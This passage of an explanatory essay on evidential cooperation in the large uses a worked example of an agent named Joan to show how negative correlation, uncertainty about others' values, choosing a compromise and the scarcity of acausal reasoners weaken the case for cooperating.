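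The correlation might also be negative. In one extension of the model, Treutlein divides players into cooperators and others, and assumes that the two groups act independently. He admits that this is not entirely realistic, because a cooperator might think the others more likely to be uncooperative if she cooperates. In Joan's example, suppose that 1% of the agents have a dependence of −0.01 and the rest have the original 0.0001. Cooperating would lose her 100 expected cooperators in the first group and gain her 99 in the second, so she would give up 1 unit and end up with one fewer expected cooperator. Defenders of ECL expect negative influence to be rare, and there is no obvious reason why agents who reason like Joan would tend to do the opposite, but even rare exceptions can outweigh positive links this weak.

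Joan and the other agents also have to know what each other wants. If the others' attempts to help her succeed only 40% of the time, her expected gain falls from 2 to 0.8, which is less than she gives up by helping them. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about distant agents' values. His practical advice doesn't rely on the details of those values, because it favors moral reflection and cooperation, which are useful to agents with many different aims.

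Even well-informed agents have to settle on the same compromise. One proposal is to put everyone's utilities on a common scale and maximise the sum, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which agents might converge on because plausible principles support it. He also shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving this compromise and making its own. Each agent would then also have to work out which group to join.

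Finally, few agents may consider acausal influence. If Joan gives to charity out of kindness, her choice may be correlated with the choices of kind agents everywhere. But once she asks what her giving would reveal about them, she is deciding differently from most of them. If only a thousand agents in a million consider acausal influence, and she has none over the others, she needs a dependence of 0.05 with each of that thousand.

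Treutlein's model suggests that if the universe is large enough, it doesn't matter how small a share of agents are cooperators, because the others don't count toward either the gains or the losses. The distribution of cooperators among the types does matter. If agents who share Joan's values are ten times as likely to be cooperators as agents who don't, she mostly influences agents who already want what she wants. The compromise then has to offer her ten times as much, relative to what she gives up, as it would if cooperators were equally common among all types.
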